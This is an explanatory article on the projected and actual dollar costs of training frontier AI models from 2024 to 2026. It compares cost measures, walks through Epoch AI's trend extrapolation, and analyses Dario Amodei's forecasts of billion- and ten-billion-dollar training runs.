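# Projected and actual costs of training frontier AI models, 2024 to 2026

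## What the cost of training a model can mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and usually among those that took the most computation to train. A developer trains one by running tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. From 2024 on, researchers and company heads gave dollar figures and dates for training costs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) extrapolated from past models to training runs costing more than one billion dollars by 2027. Also in 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke of training runs costing ten billion dollars by 2026.

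"The cost of training" can mean several quantities that differ widely. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million by one measure and $800 million by another, and both figures are reasonable.

### How developers train a model

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, the developer feeds it enormous quantities of text, and software adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the numbers to make attempts like the better ones more likely.

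Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can do at most about 989 trillion of these operations per second.

The final training run is the computation that produces the released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) count both pre-training and post-training as part of it. Before that run, developers do smaller-scale experiments, generate synthetic training data, test ideas that fail, and train models they never release. Some people include this earlier work when they quote a training cost and others don't, and they often don't say which.

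### The competing measures

The narrowest measure is amortised cost. Chips outlast a training run, so Cottier and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group Epoch AI, charge the run only for the value the chips lose while it lasts, plus electricity. They derive the loss from the pace at which newer chips undercut older ones, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip worth about 72 per cent of its purchase price after one year. Their formula for the hardware part is:

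amortised cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The last two factors multiply to about 0.32, so a chip that trains for a full year uses up roughly a third of its starting value. The result depends heavily on the hardware's expected lifespan. Epoch AI's cost model of a data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment gives an annual cost of about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

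Cloud-rental cost is a simpler measure that multiplies the chip-hours of the final run by a market price for renting a chip. Stanford's AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field, used it in 2024. On average, it is about twice the amortised cost. Cottier and colleagues expect it to overstate what frontier developers pay, because these developers either own their chips or negotiate private rates. The first reason no longer applies to two of the biggest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so they do pay rent, though presumably not at the public price.

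Both of those measures cover only the final training run. Development cost also includes experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated, from scattered evidence about earlier models, that the whole development effort uses 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. They estimated GPT-4's amortised hardware cost at $90 million for the entire project. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost for the four models they examined. Development cost still leaves out the purchase of training data and the buildings that house the cluster (the connected group of chips used for training).

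Company accounts and leaked budgets usually give a different figure, research compute, which is everything a company spends in a year on computing for experiments and training. It excludes inference, which is running finished models for users. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu made the same calculation for two Chinese developers that had just gone public, and found that the share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai.

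These shares are hard to reconcile with the multiplier of 1.2 to 4, which implies that the final run is at least a quarter of the compute behind a model. Part of the explanation must be that a year's research compute also pays for work that belongs to no particular model. Experiments may also have grown relative to final runs since GPT-4. Dividing a company's yearly figure by the number of models it released therefore doesn't give the cost of one model. Final-run compute and total development compute can even move in opposite directions. GPT-5 had a smaller final run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI judged that it probably took more compute to develop once experiments are counted, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute had risen from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

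Hardware acquisition cost is the full price of the chips, servers and network. The $800 million figure for GPT-4 is of this kind. It is the natural figure to quote for anyone who builds or finances clusters, or who wants to know which organisations can afford to compete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper, estimates the hardware cost of Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, at $7 billion as of March 2025. Headline figures for data centres often also include the building and its electrical equipment. When Epoch AI introduced its data on such sites, it put the typical total at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

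The largest numbers in circulation are compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for capacity in future years. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which covers Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, reports a compute expense of $5.6 billion for the second quarter and commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), put the commitments in the same filing at roughly $800 billion. The two totals probably differ only in what they include, because the gap is about the size of two items that Forlini lists separately: up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX and $125.2 billion of rent for data centres that Anthropic will lease directly. Neither total is a training cost, since some of the contracts run for twenty years and much of the capacity will serve customers.

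Executives' figures are the hardest to classify, because they tend to say what "a model" or "a run" costs without saying how they calculated it. When Amodei put a single run in 2024 at close to a billion dollars, Cottier and colleagues had to infer that he meant an amortised cost.

### The arithmetic

Most outside estimates of a single run come from two short formulas:

chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

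cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or from one another, or while engineers restart a failed job. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. They assume less for reinforcement learning (5 to 20 per cent in the body of their article, 1 to 10 per cent in its appendix), because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts, which keeps chips less busy. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, uses 40 per cent throughout. Halving the assumed utilisation doubles the estimated cost of the same model.

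A hypothetical run on 100,000 chips for 90 days would use 216 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost $432 million. Buying the cluster would cost $4 billion, if each chip costs $40,000 with its share of servers and network. With the peak speed of an H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, the run would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. At 20 per cent utilisation, training the same model on those chips would take 180 days, and the rent would reach $864 million.

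On the same facts, new chips lose about 8 per cent of their value, or $318 million, over 90 days by the formula of Cottier and colleagues. Electricity adds around $20 million if each chip draws a kilowatt and the site pays the average industrial rate in Epoch AI's data centre model.

| Measure | How it comes about | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the final run | Lost chip value plus electricity | about $340 million |
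| Cloud-rental cost of the final run | 216 million chip-hours at $2 | $432 million |
| Compute for the whole development, at rental prices | 1.2 to 4 times the final run | $520 million to $1.7 billion |
| Hardware acquisition cost | 100,000 chips at $40,000 | $4 billion |
| Hardware plus building and power equipment | Hardware at $30 billion of every $44 billion | about $5.9 billion |
| Five-year contract for the same chips | 100,000 chips at $2 an hour, day and night | about $8.8 billion |

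On these facts, a forecast of "a multi-billion-dollar run" would be right if it meant the cost of the machines and wrong if it meant the cost of the run. More information about the cluster would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about what "cost" means.

Both prices in the example are open to dispute. The rental price of $2 an hour is the general rate Epoch AI used for 2024. By mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, and the median advertised rate in one sample was $3.53, as EconoTimes reported in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, renting the chips for the same run would cost $592 million or $762 million. The purchase price is even less certain. The H100 chip alone cost $34,000 at launch, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and the mark-ups that Cottier and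 colleagues apply for servers and network would raise that to nearly $69,000. But $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt works out at about $30,000 per chip if each draws a kilowatt. Large buyers presumably pay well below list price, and the example's $40,000 is a round number between these two estimates.

### How to check a projection

Before comparing a projected cost with an actual one, it is necessary to check that both measure the same thing. A projection about a final training run needs evidence about a final run. A company's yearly compute bill cannot confirm it, however large the bill. The existence of a big cluster cannot confirm it either, because the owner may split the cluster among many experiments or use it to serve customers, and a run may occupy only part of it.

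Dates are a smaller source of ambiguity. "By 2027" can mean the start of that year or its end. A run may also finish months before the company releases the model, so a forecast about runs "in training" can come true well before anyone outside the company can tell. Denain and Wu allow for this delay by matching a year's spending to the models that came out a quarter later.

A cost threshold also depends on which year's dollars it uses. Cottier and colleagues chart acquisition costs in 2023 dollars, and a threshold in those dollars is harder to reach than the same number in 2026 dollars. They also report Amodei as expecting "up to ten billion-dollar training runs", which, because of the hyphenation, a reader could take as ten runs at a billion dollars each. Amodei was talking about runs that cost ten billion dollars.

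A claim that somebody will spend a given sum on a training run is true if one company does so, while a claim about what frontier models cost in general requires several developers to reach that sum. Cottier and colleagues extrapolate the cost of the most expensive *publicly announced* model, so a costlier model that a company trained but did not announce would not count. Such a model could plausibly exist by late 2026.

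The quality of the evidence also varies. Audited accounts deserve the most trust, because an outside auditor has tested the totals and the company faces legal penalties if it misstates them. A prospectus for a share sale is almost as reliable. It typically combines audited yearly accounts with more recent figures that have had less scrutiny. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard warnings that its contents may change and that the US securities regulator has not judged whether they are accurate.

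Leaked documents rank below that. They can be very detailed, but they often contain plans rather than results, and they reach the public through reporters who had only part of the information. The OpenAI figures for 2024 come from papers that investors received in September of that year, so the last quarter was a projection. Epoch AI warns against treating the figures as completely reliable, but found the totals plausible when it checked them against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its reported heavy losses. In its comparison of company spending, Epoch AI also relied on a press report for Anthropic's 2025 research compute, $4.1 billion, whereas it could use the companies' own filings for MiniMax and Z.ai.

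A number that a company head mentions offhand in an interview is weak evidence, since it may be rounded or promotional. Testimony is better evidence, but it can still describe planned rather than actual spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to an Epoch AI article on who uses the world's AI chips, but that figure was a plan, since the year had not ended.

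Outside estimates come last. For the final run of GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 an hour, partly on the strength of satellite images of the site. Multiply the three low ends and the run costs $130 million; multiply the three high ends and it costs $1.19 billion. (The real uncertainty is narrower, as all three inputs are unlikely to sit at the same extreme.)

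The best evidence mostly covers a company's annual spending, which auditors check, rather than the cost of one model. For a single model, there is usually only an outside estimate. We can therefore usually give only a probability that a projection about a single training run was correct, and if the actual cost was within a factor of two of the projected threshold, we may never know for sure.

### Why companies rarely publish the figure

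Developers seldom explain why they don't disclose training costs, so the reasons given here are partly inferred. The obvious reason is commercial secrecy. Anyone who knows what a run cost and roughly what the developer paid per chip-hour can work back to the training compute, and from that make a fair guess at the model's size. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing and also compete with it, could learn about its compute requirements and use the knowledge in their own strategies. Rivals would also like to know how a developer divides its budget. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, as Denain and Wu observe, a competitor who learns the answer could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

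Accounting is probably an important reason too. Financial statements report expenses by period and broad category, and companies don't generally have to report the cost of each product. OpenAI's leaked figures for 2024 list $3 billion of "training" compute separately from a "research" expense that the company spreads over several years. Epoch AI added the two together because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes them.

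There may be no single correct figure for a model's training cost, even inside the company that built it. One pre-trained model can serve as the base for half a dozen releases, and one set of experiments can inform several generations of models, so the company has to decide how much of that shared cost to assign to each. When a developer publishes a figure, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for its V3 model, readers who skip the definition can easily mistake the cost of the final training run for the cost of the whole project.

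## Epoch AI's extrapolation to a billion-dollar run by 2027

Developers rarely publish what their models cost, so Cottier and colleagues estimated the costs from the chips each developer used, fitted a trend line, and extended it from GPT-4 to a billion dollars. Their projection is easier to check than most because they specify that it covers the amortised cost of the final training run. Earlier forecasts of the dollar cost of future runs were based on much less evidence.

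### Earlier forecasts

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report on when developers would be able to afford the computation for AI that could transform the world economy. As one input, Cotra forecast that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, and that this figure would then double about every two years. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, cost about $2 million to train, so Cotra was forecasting a 500-fold rise in five years. Part of the increase came from Cotra's view that the most expensive run would probably be one that the developer never released, and that such runs cost two to eight times as much as released ones. In 2022 Cotra lowered the odds of a billion-dollar run by 2025.

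Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figure with forecasts from "superforecasters", people with strong records at prediction, in a 2022 tournament. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Many of them had estimated what runs cost at the time and multiplied that by a modest factor. But the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August. If GPT-4 cost $40 million, a secret run that was already complete had cost about as much as their median forecast for the end of 2024.

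Lohn and Musser argued in *AI and Compute* that training compute could not keep growing at its recent pace for long, partly because training was expensive, and that growth might already be slowing.

Ben Cottier, who later led the 2024 paper, first attempted to estimate a cost trend in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (January 2023). Cottier took 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 and divided each one's training compute by the number of operations a dollar of hardware would buy, assuming that chips ran at 35 per cent of peak speed and lasted two years. Costs had risen about 3.1 times a year across the whole sample, but only about 1.6 times a year among the 25 "large-scale" systems. Extrapolating the slower trend gave a cost of about $80 million for an average large-scale system in 2030, which now looks far too low, probably because of how the large-scale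 systems were selected. Cottier had mostly picked systems well above the general trend in compute, and the 2024 paper found that this method leaves out many early models and lowers the estimated growth rate.

Cottier's mechanical extrapolation put the most expensive training run at about $60 million at the start of 2025. After adjusting for likely biases, partly by intuition, Cottier estimated $380 million for the year's most expensive run, with a 90 per cent range of $55 million to $1.5 billion. In Epoch AI's later table of costs, the first figure is close to the record at the start of 2025, $50 million for Meta's Llama 3.1, and the second is closer to the record in July, when xAI released Grok 4 at $500 million. On the same evidence, Cotra's $1 billion forecast was too high by a factor of two, which is a small error for a forecast made five years ahead. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective,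 *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, also rates Cotra's spending assumptions as close, and attributes the report's late dates for advanced AI mainly to an underestimate of how fast algorithms would improve.

### How Cottier and colleagues fitted the trend

For their 2024 paper, Cottier and colleagues started with Epoch AI's database of 796 notable machine learning models and kept the 276 that had an estimate of training compute and a publication date between October 2015 and the end of 2023. From these they took every model that had ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, which left 45 in the first version of the paper, from May 2024. In a later version they dropped fine-tuned copies of models already on the list, to avoid counting costs twice, and 41 remained. The sample mixes language models with image classifiers and game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which has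 a large effect on the growth rate.

They priced the runs in three ways. For the amortised measure, they collected 52 purchase prices. Where they knew only the price of a single chip, they multiplied it by 1.64, an average from three Nvidia products, to cover the rest of the server, and by 1.23 to cover the network. For electricity, they assumed that Nvidia chips draw 75 per cent of their rated power on average and Google's chips 43 per cent. For the cloud-rental measure, they had 90 rental prices and used the rate for a three-year commitment by default, because the quotes they requested from cloud providers were well below list price.

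The third method, total development cost, took more work, and Epoch AI applied it to only four models. It added the cost of staff to the cost of compute for experiments. To estimate staff costs, Epoch AI counted the people named on each model's paper, guessed how much of their time each spent on the model (5 to 80 per cent for most models), and multiplied by pay of $210,000 to $690,000 a year.

With a cost for each model, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against publication date:

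log₁₀(cost) = a + b × year

The slope *b* came out at 0.38, so costs grew by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4, each year. The two versions of the paper differ in the sample, in the intervals and in how they label them:

| Method | First version: growth per year (95% interval) | Later version: growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 2.4 (2.0 to 3.1), 45 models | 2.4 (2.0 to 2.9), 41 models |
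| The same, without models trained on Google's chips | 2.9 (2.3 to 3.8), 23 models | 3.0 (2.4 to 3.7), 22 models |
| Cloud rental | 2.6 (2.1 to 3.2), 40 models | 2.5 (2.1 to 3.1), 36 models |

The change of label makes little practical difference. The interval covers uncertainty in the average growth of the whole sample, not how far the next record-breaking model might fall from the trend line. Individual models fall far from the line, and publication date accounts for only 58 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of cost.

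The estimated growth rate changed little when Cottier and colleagues used the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10, or when they assumed faster or slower depreciation. This is to be expected, because an error that multiplies every model's cost by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. An error would have to grow or shrink over the years to change it.

### GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and the AI Index

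GPT-4 had the highest amortised cost in the sample, at $40 million. Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, was second at $30 million, although it used more than twice as much training compute as GPT-4. On average, AI chips made up 44 per cent of a frontier model's amortised cost, other server components 29 per cent, networking 17 per cent and electricity 9 per cent.

Development costs were several times higher. Hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of them for the four models, so the $90 million of hardware behind GPT-4 implies a total of about $140 million to $190 million. Staff made up most of the rest. Their share was highest for Gemini Ultra, at 49 per cent, but Cottier and colleagues suspect that this estimate is too high. Google's paper named 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. The researchers assumed that the 428 people in the most junior category spent about 1 per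 cent of their time on the project, but even that may be too high.

Stanford's AI Index for 2024 put the cost of the same final runs much higher, at $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. Cottier and colleagues supplied these estimates too, using the cloud-rental method. The rental cost is about twice the amortised cost for GPT-4, which is the usual ratio, but more than six times for Gemini Ultra, mainly because Google trained it on its own chips.

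Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPUs (tensor processing units), which it rents out but doesn't sell, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 chip cost $2,203 to manufacture and that a comparable Nvidia chip would have sold for $12,119, and they used the geometric mean of the two, $5,176, as the chip's value. Adding the chip's share of the server and network brings this to about $10,400. They depreciated the chips from their announcement in 2021, so about half of this value was lost before training began. The remaining $5,200 or so then falls by about a third a year, or 19 cents an hour. A customer renting the same chip also pays for Google's overheads and profit, and the rental price doesn't halve just because the chip is two years old.

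The amortised cost approximates what Google gave up by using its chips for Gemini Ultra, provided it had no better use for them. If Google could have rented them to customers, it gave up something closer to the rental figure. The amortised cost is too low for a developer that rents its computing, as OpenAI does, because the developer also pays the cloud provider's profit.

The guess at the TPU price strongly affects the cost estimates, because the two numbers behind it differ by a factor of more than five. Cottier and colleagues put the 90 per cent range for amortised costs at 0.2 to 5 times the estimate for models trained on TPUs, and 0.3 to 4 times for models trained on GPUs (chips like Nvidia's). The effect is visible in Epoch AI's cost table, which lists GPT-3 at $2 million and Google's LaMDA at $200,000, although the two used roughly the same amount of compute.

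Cottier and colleagues could compare their estimates with real spending for only two models. BLOOM was an open model from a research collaboration that spent about €3 million in all. The final run used 37 per cent of the project's energy, which suggests it cost $1.2 million. Their amortised estimate was $0.8 million to $0.9 million and their rental estimate was $2 million. Meta's OPT-175B ran for 793.5 hours at a reported $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental estimate of $1.5 million was 25 per cent too low and the amortised estimate of $0.7 million was 65 per cent too low. The amortised method gave too low a figure both times, which suggests its estimate for GPT-4 is also too low, though two small models from 2022 can't establish by how much. Cottier and colleagues acknowledge that costs may pass a billion dollars sooner than their trend implies.

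### From $40 million to $1 billion

The extrapolation needs only a starting cost and a growth rate:

years to $1 billion = ln($1 billion ÷ $40 million) ÷ ln(2.4) = 3.22 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 3.7

Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the trend reaches $1 billion in November 2026 and about $1.1 billion by the start of 2027. In the first version of their paper, Cottier and colleagues wrote that the largest training run in 2027 would cost over $1 billion. In the later version, they narrowed this to the most expensive *publicly announced* model by the start of 2027, which they said would cost about $1 billion. Amodei's figure for 2024 was well above this trend.

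The date moves a good deal with the inputs, all of which come from the paper except the growth rate of 3.5, which Epoch AI published later, and the AI Index's cost for GPT-4:

| Starting cost of GPT-4 | Growth per year | Years to $1 billion | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 2.4 | 3.7 | November 2026 |
| $40 million | 2.0 (low end of the interval) | 4.6 | November 2027 |
| $40 million | 2.9 (high end of the interval) | 3.0 | March 2026 |
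| $40 million | 3.5 | 2.6 | October 2025 |
| $12 million (0.3 times the estimate) | 2.4 | 5.1 | April 2028 |
| $160 million (4 times the estimate) | 2.4 | 2.1 | April 2025 |
| $78 million (cloud rental) | 2.5 | 2.8 | December 2025 |

Uncertainty about the growth rate shifts the projected date of a billion-dollar run by about 20 months, and uncertainty about GPT-4's cost shifts it by three years. The paper's headline interval for the growth rate, 2.0 to 2.9, therefore leaves out the larger source of error.

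The extrapolation also starts, oddly, from GPT-4, which cost far more than most of its contemporaries, even though the line describes the average of the ten largest models at a time. (Epoch AI's table lists Inflection-2 and Falcon-180B, both from later in 2023, at $10 million each.) It therefore assumes that some model in 2027 will be about as far above the average as GPT-4 was. That assumption may be reasonable, but the regression doesn't show that it is.

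The record cost of training a model has risen in jumps. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, reached $4 million in December 2019. Almost three years later the record was still only $5 million, set by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 raised it eightfold within four months. Llama 3.1 raised it slightly in July 2024, and Grok 4 multiplied it by ten a year after that. A smooth curve through these points may describe the decade well but give the wrong year for the record passing a particular threshold.

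### From 2.4 to 3.5 times a year

Epoch AI now publishes a faster rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard it last updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020, and the growth of chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year since 2023. It gives the growth of training costs as 3.5 times a year. The three numbers fit together, because a developer that wants five times as much compute, from chips that do 1.49 times as much per dollar, has to spend

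5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

times as much. The small remainder is well within the rounding. Stanford HAI (2025), which publishes the AI Index, puts the fall in the cost of a given amount of hardware performance at 30 per cent a year, and 5 × 0.7 is 3.5. The result is no more precise than its inputs, though. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 for compute growth, which by the same division means that costs grew between 2.7 and 4.0 times a year.

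There is little evidence that the change from 2.4 to 3.5 reflects an acceleration after 2024. Epoch AI's cost table now includes Grok 4 and still comes with a growth rate of 2.4. The faster rate could also already be derived from Epoch AI's numbers when the paper came out. In June 2024 Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, the dashboard's predecessor, listed compute growth of 4 to 5 times a year alongside cost growth of 2 to 3. If hardware improves 1.38-fold a year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, compute growth of 4 to 5 implies cost growth of 2.9 to 3.6.

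Most of the difference probably comes from which models each figure covers. The 2024 paper covers models from 2015 onward, from image classifiers to game-playing systems, and includes Google's models at the low TPU cost. The dashboard's compute figure tracks the five largest language models at any given time, starting in 2020. Cottier and colleagues found that leaving out models trained on TPUs raised their growth rate to 3.0, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7 that includes 3.5.

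The costs in Epoch AI's table allow a rough test of the other two differences, the start date and the type of model. Cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from OpenAI Five in December 2019 to Grok 4 in July 2025, and by a factor of 2.9 a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4. Starting with AlphaGo Zero in 2017 also gives 2.4. The start date by itself hardly matters, but some early game-playing systems were very expensive for their time, so a trend that includes them starts higher and rises more slowly. The faster rate is therefore the better guide for forecasting the cost of language models, although 2.9 is still noticeably lower than 3.5.

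Epoch AI has published at least one growth rate in between. The title of Cottier and Rahman's *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (2024) implies that costs grow about 2.8 times a year. At 2.4 times a year, they would take nine and a half months to double.

So far, growth in training costs has fallen between the two rates. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, the record in July 2025 would be about $305 million if costs grew 2.4 times a year and about $730 million if they grew 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $500 million. This is only one model, and the cost estimates for both GPT-4 and Grok 4 are uncertain, so the comparison isn't enough to establish which rate is more accurate.

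Hardware also improves less evenly than dividing 5 by 1.49 implies. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Before that move, developers could increase compute almost entirely by spending more or training for longer. Those that switched to Blackwell could double their compute for about the same money.

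### Whether any run has cost a billion dollars

No published estimate shows that a training run has cost a billion dollars on the measure that Cottier and colleagues used. The highest figure in Epoch AI's cost table is still the $500 million for Grok 4. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record up to July 2026 and puts it in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, but it uses Epoch AI's data and so is not independent confirmation. In a summary of its findings from 2026, Epoch AI also names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

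Half a billion dollars is close to the threshold, given the quality of the estimates. If the paper's error range for GPU-trained models applies to Grok 4, its cost could be anywhere from $150 million to $2 billion. Whether it reached a billion could also depend on how cost is measured. On average, the paper found that renting cost twice the amortised figure, which would put Grok 4 at about a billion dollars. But that ratio comes from models released before 2024, and rental prices for the H100 have since been low relative to its purchase price. In the hypothetical run on 100,000 chips, renting cost only about a quarter more than the amortised figure. There is little doubt that hardware acquisition costs have passed a billion dollars. GPT-4's cluster had already cost $800 million, and Cottier and colleagues found that such costs grew 2.5 times a year. On that trend, the record would have passed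 a billion dollars within months of GPT-4's release.

Developers have quite possibly carried out a larger run since Grok 4. Starting from $500 million in July 2025, costs would reach $1 billion in April 2026 at the slower growth rate and in January 2026 at the faster one. Developers also have enough hardware for a run of that size. Grok 4's training works out at about 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, so with a year's improvement in hardware, $1 billion would buy about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform that many operations in about a month.

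However, developers may not have used their capacity in this way. Most research compute goes into experiments, and OpenAI gave GPT-5 a smaller final run than GPT-4.5. The record has also gone unbroken for almost three years before. It seems somewhat more likely than not that a developer has spent a billion dollars on the final run of some model, released or not, but this estimate is based on trends and the size of data centres, since no one has published the chip-hours of such a run.

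Gaps in the data make the extrapolation hard to improve. Epoch AI's cost table has no entry between Grok-2 in August 2024 and Grok 4 eleven months later, and none after that. It contains nothing from OpenAI since GPT-4, nothing from Google since Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, and no Anthropic models at all. Estimating a model's cost requires knowing which chips the developer used and for how long, or at least the total training compute, and these companies have largely stopped disclosing this information. The table includes only models for which someone can estimate those inputs, so the recent end of the trend depends on a few developers, chiefly xAI and Meta, that disclosed more than their rivals or built clusters whose size outsiders could estimate.

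## Dario Amodei's forecasts of ten-billion-dollar models

Epoch AI's cost table contains no Anthropic models, so Dario Amodei has at least some information about training costs that outside researchers lack. His figures have been much higher than theirs. When he first mentioned a $10 billion model, he gave 2025 as the date. Starting from $40 million for GPT-4, the cost of the most expensive run would reach $10 billion in July 2029 if it grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and in August 2027 if it grew by a factor of 3.5.

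### What he said and when

In August 2023, Amodei suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model" (Fortune, 2024). He gave more detail to an audience of start-up founders, in a conversation that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published that September (Amodei and Midha, *Improving AI*, 2023). He said the most expensive models of the day cost, "by all accounts", about $100 million, within a factor of two. He expected several developers to have models costing around $1 billion in 2024, and models costing several billion, "perhaps even $10B", in 2025. Amodei had left OpenAI around the end of 2020, well before it trained GPT-4, so he was probably relying on hearsay for the cost of that model, the most expensive of the time.

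Amodei gave his most precise account in April 2024, in an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*. New Savanna's *Dario Amodei on "AGI" and the exponential curve* (2024) reproduces long passages of the transcript. Amodei measured cost as the number of chips a developer uses multiplied by how long it uses them, which he called "essentially dollar value" because companies mostly rent chips by the hour. He said that models of the day cost about $100 million on this basis, within a factor of two or three, and that models then in training, due out later in 2024 or early in 2025, were closer to $1 billion. He thought that in 2025 and 2026 "we'll get more towards $5 or $10 billion".

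Klein himself then raised the figure of $100 billion, asking whether that would be the next step and would shut out everyone but the biggest players. Amodei said he basically agreed, but went on to discuss only how a developer could finance such models.

Two months later Amodei used the figure himself in a podcast interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The interview is available as a machine transcript, Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024). Amodei said that if spending on a model went to "10 or a hundred billion", and if algorithms and chips kept improving, there was a good chance of models better than most humans at most things. The dollar figure was therefore part of a conditional forecast about capabilities, though he added that he thought it would happen "in 2025, 2026, maybe 2027". The forecast was very loose, covering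 a tenfold range of cost and three possible years. When Tangen asked whether he really meant a $10 billion model the following year, Amodei answered more narrowly that the training of such a model "could start sometime in 2025".

In November 2024, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that most frontier companies were operating at a scale of roughly $1 billion, within a factor of three (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said they would go to a few billion in 2025, "may go to above 10 billion" in 2026, and would probably have ambitions to build $100 billion clusters by 2027. He thought all of this would happen.

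In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and "tens of billions of dollars (at least)" to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. At the Council on Foreign Relations that spring, he listed models costing $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion to train and added "which now we're getting to". It isn't clear whether he meant only the $10 billion models or the whole series.

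### From the cost of a model to the price of a cluster

In the Klein interview, Amodei clearly meant the cost of renting cloud compute for a training run, not the amortised cost that Cottier and colleagues inferred.

The Fridman interview is much harder to interpret because Amodei's answer moved between three different quantities. Fridman had asked about the cost of building ever bigger data centres. Amodei started with companies "operating in roughly 1 billion scale", went on to "the models that exist now or are being trained now", and ended with clusters.

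Amodei later wrote in the DeepSeek essay that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best-known model at the time of the Fridman interview, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. The bottom of the range he gave Fridman, a third of a billion dollars, is several times that, which suggests that the first number wasn't the cost of a typical finished model. He was either describing company budgets or thinking of larger, unreleased models at Anthropic or elsewhere. The second is quite possible, since he called Sonnet mid-sized and told Fridman that Anthropic still planned to release a bigger version, Claude 3.5 Opus.

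By the time of the essay, Amodei was measuring cost by the purchase price of hardware. He estimated that 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, cost around $1 billion, or about $20,000 each. At that price a million chips cost $20 billion, so "millions of chips" and "tens of billions of dollars" describe the same expense.

Amodei's forecasts of "a $10 billion model in 2026" and "$100 billion clusters by 2027" describe computing on nearly the same scale, a year apart. At $40,000 a chip, including servers and network, a $100 billion cluster has 2.5 million chips. Renting that many for 90 days at $2 an hour costs $10.8 billion. Reading both forecasts as the price of a model would wrongly suggest that Amodei expected costs to rise tenfold in that year.

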